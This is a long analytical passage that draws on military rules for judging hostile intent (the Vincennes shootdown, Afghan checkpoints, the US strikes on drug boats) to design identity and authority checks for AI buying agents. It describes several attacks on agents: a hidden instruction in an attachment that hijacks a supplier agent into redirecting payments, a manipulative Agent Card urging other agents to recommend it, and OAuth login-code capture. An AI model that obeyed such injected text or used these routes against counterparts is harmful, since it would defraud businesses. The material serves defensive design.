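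The number of people who died from such mistakes is harder to establish. *Tackling Tough Calls* uses United Nations figures for three types of operation that often involve judgements of hostile intent. Air strikes, searches (including night raids) and incidents at checkpoints and convoys killed 2,050 Afghan civilians from 2008 to 2013, about 70% of all the civilian deaths that the UN attributed to pro-government forces. Air strikes caused 1,513 of these deaths, and incidents at checkpoints and convoys, where misread intent is easiest to see, caused 205. The UN counted deaths by type of operation and included those caused by Afghan forces, so the total doesn't show how many people American troops killed after mistaking them for attackers.

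The US military's own studies, which the clinic cites, are better evidence because the military had little reason to exaggerate the problem. A 2013 review by a Defense Department lessons-learned office found that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and often stemmed from a mistaken perception of hostile intent. According to an Army handbook, the vast majority of civilian casualties occurred in engagements based on self-defence.

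The clinic faulted both the rule and its application. It found the definition of "imminent" too vague to guide a frightened soldier and too broad to protect civilians, and recommended a narrower one.

Many soldiers disagreed. A British soldier told Gaston that a narrow view of self-defence brought "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Another complained of fighting with one hand tied behind his back. Narrow rules can also lead to civilian deaths. French troops in the Central African Republic had such limited authority to fire that, according to a human rights investigator, armed gangs taunted them by throwing pieces of their victims' flesh. If a rule never lets troops act on an ambiguous threat, their enemies can avoid being fired on by keeping their threats ambiguous.

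This reply is strong, but hard to weigh against the casualty figures. Investigators can count the civilians whom soldiers shot by mistake, but nobody can be sure that a looser rule would have saved a soldier killed by a bomb.

Experience in Afghanistan suggests that commanders can reduce mistakes without abolishing the exception. The international force reported that the civilian casualties it caused fell by 83% between 2008 and 2014, while the American definition of hostile intent stayed the same. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic attributes some of this fall to orders from senior commanders that restricted air strikes, night raids and the use of force at checkpoints. Foreign troops were also leaving by the end of that period, which must explain part of the fall.

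### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that its crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. About seven minutes after take-off the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

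The crew did check the aircraft's identity by calling it repeatedly on the radio, reading its transponder signal and looking in the airline timetables. But most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, and the pilots may not have recognised the others as meant for them. A crewman missed the flight in the timetable, and it was running late. Crew members reported that the aircraft was sending a military transponder code and descending towards the ship, but the ship's own recordings showed that it was sending a civilian code and climbing.

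The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the equipment had worked and that stress had probably led the crew to distort what it showed them. Once someone had announced an F-14, the crew interpreted each new piece of information to fit. Their checks looked like separate confirmations but were no longer independent, like five right answers from an impostor who has stolen the supplier's mailbox.

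Rogers also had a recent example of the opposite mistake. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark did not fire, and the Navy removed its captain. Afterwards, American commanders in the Gulf had clear encouragement not to wait for the first hit.

We can work out roughly how sure Rogers needed to be. Suppose he counted only lives, the aircraft was either an attacker or an airliner carrying 290 people, and waiting would have let an attacker kill 37 of his crew, as many as died on the Stark. Firing then saves lives on average only if the chance of an attacker is above 290/(290 + 37), or 89%. If he expected to lose his whole crew of about 350, the threshold drops to 45%. "Reasonable certainty" could describe the first figure but hardly the second, and the rules didn't help him choose between them.

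The Pentagon found that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, and did not discipline him. A rule that judges the shooter by what he believed is fair to him, but it can leave nobody responsible for how he came to believe it.

### The strikes on suspected drug boats

The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes to decide, but time pressure explains much less in the current dispute about identification before force. Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration accuses of smuggling drugs. The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026) reported that over 70 strikes had killed at least 240 people by late October 2026. Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026) reported that another strike on 30 November killed six people.

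The administration has told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, that the smugglers are unlawful combatants, and that it is acting in self-defence. Bertrand and Cohen's *Classified Justice Department opinion authorizes strikes on secret list of cartels* reports that the department set out the argument in a classified opinion, claiming that many cartels pose an imminent threat to Americans and that the president may therefore order lethal attacks on them. This position combines the two routes. It treats cartel members as part of an enemy force, so troops may attack them on sight, and it justifies this by the threat that drugs pose.

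*Pentagon shifts to Pacific strikes seeking stronger link between targets*, by Bertrand and Cohen for CNN, covers a classified briefing in October 2025. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said afterwards that officials had told lawmakers "they do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessel". She told The Intercept (2025) that officials only had to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate. At a separate briefing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described a campaign that relies on intelligence about vessels, according to CNN reporting relayed by the Latin Times.

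Targeting people by status requires knowing that each one belongs to the enemy force, but not knowing their names, since no army learns the name of each enemy soldier before it fires. A boat's link to a cartel is weak evidence that a particular person aboard is a member, because he may be a fisherman hired for one trip or a passenger. CBS News' *Latest U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 3 in eastern Pacific* reports that Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, has argued that some of the people on the boats were innocent, which the U.S. administration denies.

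Jacobs also said that the administration did not want to detain or try survivors because it could not meet the burden of proof. If her account is right, officials needed less evidence to kill the people on a boat than to prosecute the survivors. That is normal in war, where soldiers don't collect evidence for a trial before they shoot at an enemy army, so whether it was acceptable here depends largely on whether there is a war.

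Many legal scholars deny that there is an armed conflict. An analysis of the boat strikes in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the law of armed conflict doesn't apply and that, even if it did, neither the drugs nor the boats nor the people would be lawful targets. A later Justice Department memo, on the capture of Venezuela's president, treats assistance with "war-sustaining activities" as taking part in hostilities, which removes a civilian's protection. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects that reading. Such a broad test would make targets of a great many people who finance or supply one side of a war.

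The 2005 Standing Rules limited force in counterdrug operations to self-defence unless the defence secretary directed otherwise. The secretary could therefore lift the limit without rewriting the rules, but the law might still forbid what he then ordered.

Outsiders have had little chance to test the administration's case. The opinion on the boats was still secret in late October 2026, when a federal judge gave the government 14 days to tell him who had read it, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether the military followed its targeting procedure, but not whether the strikes were legal. Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, reported that the Pentagon claims the strikes killed no civilians. If officials count everyone on a linked boat as a combatant, their count of civilian deaths will be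 zero however accurate the identifications were.

The US Coast Guard has stopped and boarded suspected smuggling boats for decades. Boarding is slower than firing a missile and exposes the boarding party to some danger, but it lets them see who is on the boat and what it carries, and most of its outcomes can be reversed.

### Borrowing from these rules

A company writing a rule for its buying agent can borrow from the rule for aircraft, which requires identifying everything that enters the airspace, so an intruder can't avoid the check by seeming harmless. The agent can likewise check every message that names a new bank account, however friendly its tone. The company can also adopt the three control states, keeping the agent on "tight" in normal times. After discovering a fraud, it can switch the agent to "hold" and have a manager approve each payment.

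A rule for an agent that handles payments should be more careful with exceptions than a battlefield rule. Few people fake hostile intent on a battlefield because it would get them shot at, but impostors often fake urgency because it can get them money. If the agent may skip the check whenever a supplier claims that a shipment is about to be lost, impostors will soon make that claim routinely. The Afghan experience shows how broadly people can apply an exception even in good faith, and impostors would abuse this one deliberately.

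The drivers at the checkpoints and the pilots of Flight 655 failed to respond to challenges they may not have known about. A rule should therefore require the verifier to confirm that a challenge arrived before it treats silence as an answer. For the buying agent, this may only mean trying a second address or telephoning, and it prevents the agent from rejecting a good supplier whose mail server is down.

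*Rules of Engagement* recommends that each sentence on a soldier's card express one idea as a direct order, in common words and with few qualifications. Every card should carry a date so that nobody follows outdated rules. Because soldiers can't consult a card in a crisis, the chapter also recommends rehearsing with actors who become gradually more threatening. Software can look up the whole rule every time, so a company can include more detail, such as separate thresholds for large and small payments. The company should replace the military's "reasonable certainty" with numbers, since an agent has time to calculate. Rules for how software proves its identity need even more technical detail.

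The comparison with soldiers doesn't hold for self-defence. Soldiers have an exception because waiting may kill them, and no army could keep its troops' obedience without one. A buying agent has no body to protect and loses at most a deal by waiting, so a company has much less reason to let it act on a guess about a counterpart's intentions. A nervous soldier misreads one car, but a flaw in a payment rule affects every copy of the agent at once. An impostor who finds the flaw can also use it again within hours.

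## Choosing how software agents prove who they are

A rule that requires the buying agent to identify every supplier before it pays must also specify what counts as proof. Companies can choose among several schemes, and in most the supplier's agent signs a message with a secret key. The schemes differ mainly in how the buyer learns whose key it is.

### Why an AI agent is hard to identify

Fingerprints and passports work because each person has one body, which stays much the same over time. An AI agent has no body, and a copy of it passes the same tests as the original. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee there is only one copy of an agent without binding it to particular hardware. An operator could bind an agent to hardware by keeping its key in a chip that never releases the key, but this identifies the machine rather than the program running on it.

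The buyer can't identify the agent by its behaviour either. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so an agent can reply differently to the same prompt, and a small change to its instructions can alter its behaviour much more. A change in style therefore doesn't prove that a different agent is writing, and an impostor running the same model may write exactly like the real one.

It isn't obvious what counts as the same agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent a company makes from it by adding instructions and tools, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority somebody has delegated to it. A supplier that switches to a new model overnight is still the same firm. The buying agent mainly needs to know which firm is behind the message, and keys establish that fairly well.

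Many companies have lost track of their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. They also cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, a firm with 500 employees would have 72,000 software identities to manage.

### One challenge and response, step by step

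The supplier's agent can prove that it holds a private key without revealing it. The agent signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Working out the private key from the public one would take too long to be practical.

*AgentDID* builds its identity check from such keys. The supplier prepares once, before its agent meets any buyers:

1. The supplier generates two key pairs. Its agent signs everyday messages with an operational key, while an administrative key controls changes to the agent's public record. A thief who takes only the operational key can't rewrite the record.
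2. The supplier publishes both public keys in that record, under a fixed identifier. Buyers look the keys up themselves, so an impostor can't hand them a false key for that identifier.
3. An issuer that buyers trust investigates the agent and signs a credential, for instance a statement that the agent with this identifier works for this supplier. An agent can't create this evidence by simply claiming to work there.

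The buying agent runs the rest of the check when a message asks for payment:

4. It sends a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. This rules out replay, because an answer that somebody recorded last week contains the wrong number.
5. The supplier's agent puts the nonce and the credential into one message, signs it with the operational key and sends it back.
6. The buying agent looks up the public key, tests the signature and compares the nonce. This rules out anyone who can't get the private key to sign.
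7. It confirms that the credential's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers and that the issuer's signature is valid, which rules out homemade and altered credentials.
8. It confirms that the credential is about the same identifier whose key signed the message. An impostor that has copied the supplier's credential and signed with its own key fails here.
9. It confirms that the credential has not expired.

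The buying agent must still compare the name in the credential with the supplier it meant to pay. Otherwise the trading bot that posed as a better-regarded rival could pass all these tests with its own genuine credential.

Unlike the sentry's challenge word, a random number gives away nothing, and an eavesdropper who hears the answer still can't answer the next challenge.

An impostor can still pass by forwarding the buying agent's nonce to the real supplier's agent, as if running its own check, and then returning the signed answer. The usual remedy is to include the intended recipient's name in the signed message. An impostor can also pass by using a stolen private key or by fooling the issuer. *AgentDID* offers a proof that forgery is practically impossible, but the proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly.

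### Agent Cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, gives agents from different companies a common way to find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website that describes the agent, its skills and where to send requests. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0.0 of the card, eight of them mandatory. The fields for signatures and login methods are both optional, so an agent can follow the protocol and start work without proving who it is.

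To sign a card, the supplier first puts the card's contents into a standard order and spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same data. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature names a key and may give the address of a key set to fetch it from. Without a signature, somebody who tampers with the card could redirect requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks, according to *Card Signing*, a documentation page for AG2, a toolkit for building agents. Developers using AG2 must switch on signing and verification separately.

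The vendor article *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that, under the specification, operators may sign cards and clients should verify signatures when present. An attacker who substitutes a false card can avoid this check by leaving out the signature, so a buyer should refuse an unsigned card from a supplier that normally signs.

An attacker can also sign the false card with its own key and direct the buyer to a key set that contains that key. The signature will then verify. Only a list of accepted signers prevents this, and each buyer has to make its own.

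### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, the client, to a server that offers tools, such as a search engine or a company's order database. Its first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the rules then tightened. In March 2025 the protocol adopted OAuth for authentication over the web. OAuth is the system behind many "log in with" buttons. The user logs in and approves access, and the client receives a token to show with its requests. From June 2025, servers had to check that a token was meant for them.

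Operators may still run a server without any of this. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes OAuth as an optional layer of MCP.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. According to its changelog (2026), this version removes sessions and the opening handshake, so each request has to carry its own details. Clients should identify themselves on each request, but a client can give any name, so the name proves nothing without a valid token. The protocol's official blog also lists "authorization hardening" among the changes.

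A token is evidence that a user approved access, but it doesn't establish which agent is using it. In our example, the buying agent also needs to know whether the server belongs to the supplier, and the token only gives the server information about the buyer. For that check, the agent relies on the ordinary certificates that secure websites. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, point out that these certificates link a key to a domain name but don't show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use.

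### Domains, bare keys, decentralized identifiers and registries

One of the two kinds of identifier in Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses the supplier's web domain. The buyer downloads a document listing the agent's public keys and their expiry dates from the supplier's website. A buyer who already knows the supplier's domain can then connect the agent to the supplier. The supplier can also change keys without changing the agent's name, by publishing the new key before the old one expires.

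An attacker who takes over the domain can publish a false document. Prakash has each agent sign its own document and argues that this exposes a forgery unless the attacker also has the agent's private key. That works for a buyer who already knows the real key, but a first-time buyer takes the key from the document itself, so the attacker can insert a new key and sign with it.

AIP's other kind of identifier is the public key itself, which makes it self-certifying. The buyer doesn't have to look anything up, and an attacker has no domain to take over. But a long string of characters doesn't reveal which firm it belongs to, and a supplier that loses the key also loses the identity. Prakash recommends these identifiers for temporary agents that a larger agent creates and vouches for during a single task.

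Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) let an agent's owner create an identifier and control its record without depending on one provider. The World Wide Web Consortium maintains the standard, and version 1.1 became a Candidate Recommendation in March 2026. Many DID systems, including *AgentDID*, keep the records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single company can alter it. DIDs can also work without a blockchain. Because of the delays and fees, Zou and colleagues drop the blockchain that their earlier system needed but keep DIDs in their design.

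Prakash objects that trust in DIDs is circular, since a buyer still needs an outside reason to trust whoever controls the identifier. I think this is right, but the objection applies equally to bare keys. *AgentDID* supplies the outside reason through credentials from trusted issuers, so a buyer still depends on a few authorities.

A registry operator vets agents and lists the ones it approves, so buyers can accept those agents without investigating each supplier themselves. But a careless operator can mislead every buyer who relies on the list. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 67,057 entries in MCP registries that found a substantial portion of them were at risk of server hijacking. A listing is therefore worth little unless the buyer knows what the operator checked and when.

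Within a single company, administrators can use SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running process a short-lived certificate after checking the process and its machine. Prakash reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use it. SPIFFE is more mature than the schemes for agents, but it doesn't by itself help a buyer recognise another firm's agent.

### Official standards are still drafts

No official body has yet settled how AI agents should prove their identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing them, according to Otsuka and colleagues' April 2026 survey. Another NIST centre, which works on AI standards, started an initiative on agents in February 2026.

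Prakash reviews four proposals from early 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. One combines existing standards into a general model for agents, but its section on authorization contained little more than the note "TODO Security". Another ties an agent's identity to its owner's. A third covers tokens that carry details about agents, and the fourth covers creating and removing agents' accounts. All four are Internet-Drafts, which anybody can submit and which expire after six months unless someone renews them.

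In August 2026, Zou and colleagues still found no standard form of agent identity in A2A or MCP. A company that adopts a scheme now may have to replace it within a few years. It should therefore write a payment rule that states what the agent must establish, such as "the supplier's current key signed this invoice", and name the protocol in a separate document.

### Milliseconds, seconds and bytes

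Verifying a signature takes almost no time compared with running an AI model. Prakash and *AgentDID* both measured their own systems:

| Operation | Average time | Size or fee |
|---|---|---|
| AIP: verify a simple token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python | 356 bytes |
| AIP: all identity steps in a task with two agents | 2.35 ms | – |
| The two AI model calls in that task | 2,747 ms | – |
| *AgentDID*: check an agent's identity | about 6,500 ms | 1.23 KB per credential |
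| *AgentDID*: register an agent | 15,370 ms | $0.88 |

AIP's identity steps took 0.086 percent of the task's total time. The task used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model built for speed, so the share would probably be even smaller with a slower model. But Prakash ran the task only ten times and kept the network traffic on a single computer. A buyer who has to download a key document from a distant website may wait much longer for the download than for the calculations.

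*AgentDID*'s check took more than twice as long as the two model calls in Prakash's test. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for answers from a blockchain, and the check time hardly changed when 50 pairs of agents ran checks at once. The software can avoid some of this waiting by keeping a copy of records it has looked up, but an old copy may list a key that the supplier has since withdrawn.

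A full identity check that takes 6.5 seconds is a negligible delay for an invoice due in 30 days, but an agent that calls 300 tools an hour would spend more than half of that hour waiting if it ran the check every time. It could check once and then accept a short-lived token, at the risk that somebody steals the token before it expires.

Computation is cheap, so c, the cost of a check, is close to zero. But a check can still turn away genuine suppliers, because a strict program can hardly distinguish a supplier that forgot to renew its certificate from an impostor.

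### The costs that remain

Enrolment takes people's time because somebody has to establish that a key belongs to the supplier before any signature can mean much. In *AgentDID*, the issuer confirms who controls the agent, looks for a hidden statistical pattern in its text to identify the model, tries its tools and runs standard tests on it. The 88 cents for registration covers only the blockchain entry. A supplier that changes models may have to repeat much of this process.

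Keys get lost and stolen. A supplier that uses a domain or a DID can publish a replacement if it still controls the domain or the administrative key. A supplier that uses a self-certifying key has to contact every buyer and establish its identity again, and a buyer can't tell from a message announcing a new key whether it is genuine or the start of a fraud.

Revocation means withdrawing a key or credential before it expires. AIP largely avoids the need for it by using tokens that last less than an hour. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but a thief who has the private key can keep signing new ones. In Prakash's example document, the key is valid for three months. Suppliers may publish a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's own software doesn't enforce checking it, so the check is easy to skip.

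Liability is unsettled too. A valid signature identifies the key that signed an order but doesn't determine who pays if the agent exceeded its instructions. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Until one exists, the company and its supplier should agree by contract on who bears the loss from a stolen key or a mistaken credential.

Identification also reduces privacy. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the firms it deals with can compare records and work out what its owner is buying. Credentials may also reveal more than a transaction needs, such as an agent's model and test scores. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another Internet-Draft, applies a method called selective disclosure to Agent Cards. The issuer signs a hash of each fact, a short code computed from it. The agent then reveals only the facts a buyer needs, and the buyer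 recomputes their hashes to confirm that the issuer signed them. This hides the other facts, but a buyer can still recognise an agent that reuses its key.

### How far deployed systems comply

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured authentication on public MCP servers. They tested 28,715 candidates from two search engines that index machines on the internet, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 29 percent relied on a fixed password-like key, and about 30 percent used OAuth.

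Most of the open servers in the researchers' random sample seemed to be tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55 percent is not the share of sensitive systems open to strangers. But one was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records that included names, addresses and telephone numbers.

Authentication may be spreading. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers in which none had authentication, although the two studies used different methods to select servers.

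Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. On 114 of them, anyone could register as a client and choose any address to receive the login result. An attacker could register and send a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approved, the server would send the login code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token to the victim's account. The attacker's client identifier is valid, but it doesn't prove who the client is, because the server gives one to anyone who asks.

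PKCE (proof key for code exchange) prevents a thief from using a login code that someone else requested. The client generates a secret for each login, sends the server a hash of it, and must later send the secret itself to collect the token. Of the 119 servers, 81 accepted logins that omitted or weakened this step.

The 119 servers are not a random sample, because they all allowed automatic registration and outsiders could test them from start to finish. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which are probably better protected. The search engines also miss servers on private networks and behind some firewalls. So the study shows that serious flaws are common among easily reachable servers, but it can't establish the rate for MCP as a whole.

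Public Agent Cards are much rarer. In a study from November 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies may share many more privately, but a buying agent that searches the open web for new suppliers will not find many through A2A.

Two people read all 310 cards and, after settling ten disagreements, labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card described a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein to other agents as one that "should be the top recommendation" for certain tasks. People would read this as ordinary boasting, but an AI agent may treat it as an instruction. The readers judged only the text, so an agent whose card was labelled benign could still behave badly.

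A signature would not have helped, because the owner of a misleading card can sign it. The researchers therefore had nine AI models screen the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 129 benign cards, which would shut out nearly half the honest agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 and flagged only two benign cards.

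Because they had so few bad cards, the researchers also planted ten kinds of manipulation in 60 benign cards, making 600 altered versions. GPT-5.5 caught 97 percent of these and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a small model run on the researchers' own hardware, caught 34 percent. An attacker who first tested a card on the screening model would probably evade detection more often than these planted attacks did.

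Screening a card took 1.1 to 16.9 seconds on average, depending on the model and the test. GPT-5.5 took about 4.4 seconds, roughly 90,000 times as long as AIP's fastest signature check. A buyer can save most of that time by screening each card once, then again only when it changes.

### Comparing the options

The measured costs come from different machines and tests, so only the large differences between them mean much.

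| Option | What it costs | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned Agent Card | Almost nothing; seconds if an AI model screens the text | That the website served this card | An attacker replaces the card, or its owner lies in it |
| Signed Agent Card | A signature check and a list of accepted signers | Who published the card, and that nobody has altered it since | The client accepts a card without a signature, or trusts any signer |
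| OAuth token in MCP | A login, a user's approval and a server to issue tokens | That somebody approved access to an account | An impostor registers freely and captures a login code |
| Domain identifier (AIP) | Under 0.2 ms to verify a token, plus a download | That whoever controls the domain vouches for the key | An attacker takes over the domain |
| Self-certifying key (AIP) | Under 0.2 ms, with no download | That the sender holds this key | The buyer doesn't know whose key it is, or the owner loses it |
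| Registry listing | Enrolment for the supplier, a lookup for the buyer | That the operator accepted this agent | The operator vets badly or keeps an outdated entry |
| DID with credentials (*AgentDID*) | $0.88 and 15 seconds to register, 6.5 seconds per check | That the agent holds a key about which a trusted issuer has certified something | The issuer makes a mistake, or a thief takes the key |

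For a supplier the company already knows, the best choice is probably to exchange public keys when the two firms sign their contract and have the buying agent accept only those keys. This requires no registry or blockchain, and a hijacked website can't change the keys on file. If a message later announces a new key, the agent should treat it like a notice of new bank details and confirm it through a channel the firms already use.

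A new supplier has no history with the company. The agent can start with the supplier's domain, but anyone can buy a domain that looks right, so it also needs a credential or registry listing from someone who has investigated the firm. For a large first order, an employee should also call the supplier, using a number that didn't come from the message or the card.

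## Establishing authority and intent once identity is known

Suppose the supplier is genuine and its agent holds the right key, but the agent has opened a customer's attachment containing a hidden instruction to tell every buyer that the firm has changed banks. The supplier's agent sends this message to the buying agent with a valid signature and a current credential, and it answers the nonce correctly, so the buying agent pays $1,000 into a thief's account.

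Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering and point out that the identity system cannot detect that someone else now controls the agent. An agent can also cause a loss without any attacker. If the supplier's agent confirms a 40% discount that nobody at the supplier approved, the buyer has a signed promise that the supplier may refuse to honour.

Stronger keys would not prevent either loss. But the buyer could have stopped the theft by asking whether the sales agent was authorized to change the supplier's bank details, because few suppliers would allow that.

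### A chain in which each link narrows the next

Authority starts with a person. A purchasing manager authorises the buying agent, which may hand one order to a sub-agent. Each may pass on all or part of the authority it received, but never more.

Prakash builds this rule into AIP with a token made of signed blocks. The person signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and the number of times agents may delegate. Each agent that delegates adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the delegate, the narrower permissions and the purpose. It doesn't need to go back to the manager. A chain might look like this:

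| Who signs | Who receives authority | Suppliers | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Buying agent | A, B and C | $5,000 | Friday |
| Buying agent | Sub-agent | A | $1,000 | Tonight |

If the sub-agent orders parts for $1,200, supplier A can reject the order, even though it is within the manager's own limit. If the sub-agent adds a block that grants a helper $2,000, the token fails verification.

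Each block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. Prakash's software rejected all 600 test attacks, which covered six categories. Prakash also designed the protocol, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle attacks that Prakash didn't think of.

Narrowing the authority passed on at each link does not limit total spending. If the buying agent has a $5,000 budget, it could authorize three sub-agents to spend $5,000 each, and every chain would be valid on its own. Unless somebody keeps a running total, the sub-agents could spend $15,000 between them.

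The supplier can use the same kind of chain to protect its customers. It signs a delegation that lets its sales agent quote prices and confirm orders, but not change bank details. Customers can then reject a message from the agent about a new bank account because the agent lacks the authority to send it, whatever made it do so. A hijacker can still misuse the agent's permissions, for instance by confirming orders that the supplier can't fill.

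Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised an action three or four links down a chain of delegation. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so software may be unable to determine whether "manage orders" is narrower than "edit invoices". In a survey Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4 percent of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with each other.

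Some tools don't narrow permissions at all. In a beta feature that lets one agent create others, OpenAI gives the sub-agents the same tools as the original request. Among newer proposals, the IETF's *AAE* (2026), an Internet-Draft, combines a list of allowed actions with limits, an expiry time and a record of where the authority came from.

### Testing a payment mandate

The most detailed scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 is meant to give merchants proof of what a user wanted, so they don't have to infer it from an agent's behaviour. The proof is a mandate, a signed record of what somebody approved.

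AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase that an agent makes while its user is away. With our purchasing manager as the user, it works like this:

1. The buying agent drafts "open" mandates that state conditions, such as the permitted merchants, the items and the budget. They include the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows the conditions to the manager. Her approval produces the signed mandates.
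3. The supplier sends a signed checkout with the exact items and price.
4. The buying agent signs "closed" mandates for this purchase, tied to the checkout by a hash, and presents them together with the open ones.
5. The supplier tests the signatures, recomputes the hash and compares the checkout with every condition.
6. The firm that holds the company's payment details makes a similar test of the payment mandate before it releases anything to pay with.
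7. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts, which either side can use in a dispute.

All these tests must run in deterministic code, even at a firm that uses a language model for everything else. AP2's *Agent Authorization* adds that a verifier must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed, so a merchant with outdated software can't overlook a new kind of spending limit. The merchant may send the purchase back for the user to approve directly.

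The protocol's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, but one of their safeguards works only if the agent obeys it. After presenting an open mandate, an agent must not present it again unless it receives a rejection. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule and show the same mandate to two suppliers at once, and both would find it valid. The firm that holds the payment details is more likely to notice, because it should receive both payment mandates.

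A mandate also can't make a loose instruction precise. If the manager approves "brackets from supplier A, up to $1,000", a hijacked buying agent can spend $999 on brackets nobody needs. Tighter conditions and short expiry times limit the damage. The example mandate in AP2's documentation lasts one hour.

The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. A company that uses sub-agents therefore has to combine AP2 with another delegation chain or have the manager sign a separate mandate for each sub-agent.

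### What developers tell their models about unverified claims

An agent that receives a message that comes without a mandate has to decide how much of it to believe. That decision depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and two large developers publish how they want their models to behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* assumes that Claude, the company's AI model, usually can't verify who is writing. Anthropic wants Claude to choose one response for everyone who might plausibly send a given message, as in our earlier method for estimating p. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be careful. The closer scrutiny makes sense because an impostor seldom gains much by asking for caution.

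An agent may relay an approval that it has no authority to give, and authority to approve can't expand as it passes down a chain of agents. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a relayed approval of this kind as a report that somebody approved, and to check it against other information when the action is consequential, especially if it is harmful or irreversible.

If a sub-agent writes that the manager has approved a new bank account, the buying agent has learned only that the sub-agent says so, and it should ask the manager. Otsuka and colleagues describe a login standard that can send the approval request to a device the person registered in advance. They doubt it can keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make, but a company could still use it for the few payments that matter most.

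OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the sources of a model's instructions in a chain of command, which includes the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. An approval in another agent's output would presumably count as information too. A user's message doesn't gain authority by claiming to come from OpenAI.

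Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. A buyer who learns that the supplier's agent runs on Claude or a GPT model therefore knows how the developer intended the model to behave, which is weaker evidence than a record of what the agent has done.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but accepts that rules make more sense when errors are severe or when a lack of rules would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Both conditions apply to changes of bank details. A company should therefore block unconfirmed changes in ordinary code rather than rely on the model to catch fraudulent requests.

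### Test tasks and attestation

Evidence of what the supplier's agent intends to do is much weaker than evidence of its authority.

The trial task that *AgentDID* adds to its identity check tests whether the counterpart is ready to work. In the published example, the verifier sends a fresh piece of text. The counterpart has to summarise it, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's hash with another, all before a deadline. A correct answer shows that the counterpart is online and that its model and tools work. Its response time gives a rough idea of how busy it is.

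A second test detects lost context. Each side computes a hash of the conversation so far, and the counterpart signs its hash and sends it. If the two hashes differ, the agents don't have the same history, perhaps because one of them restarted. The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, including less than one second for the context test.

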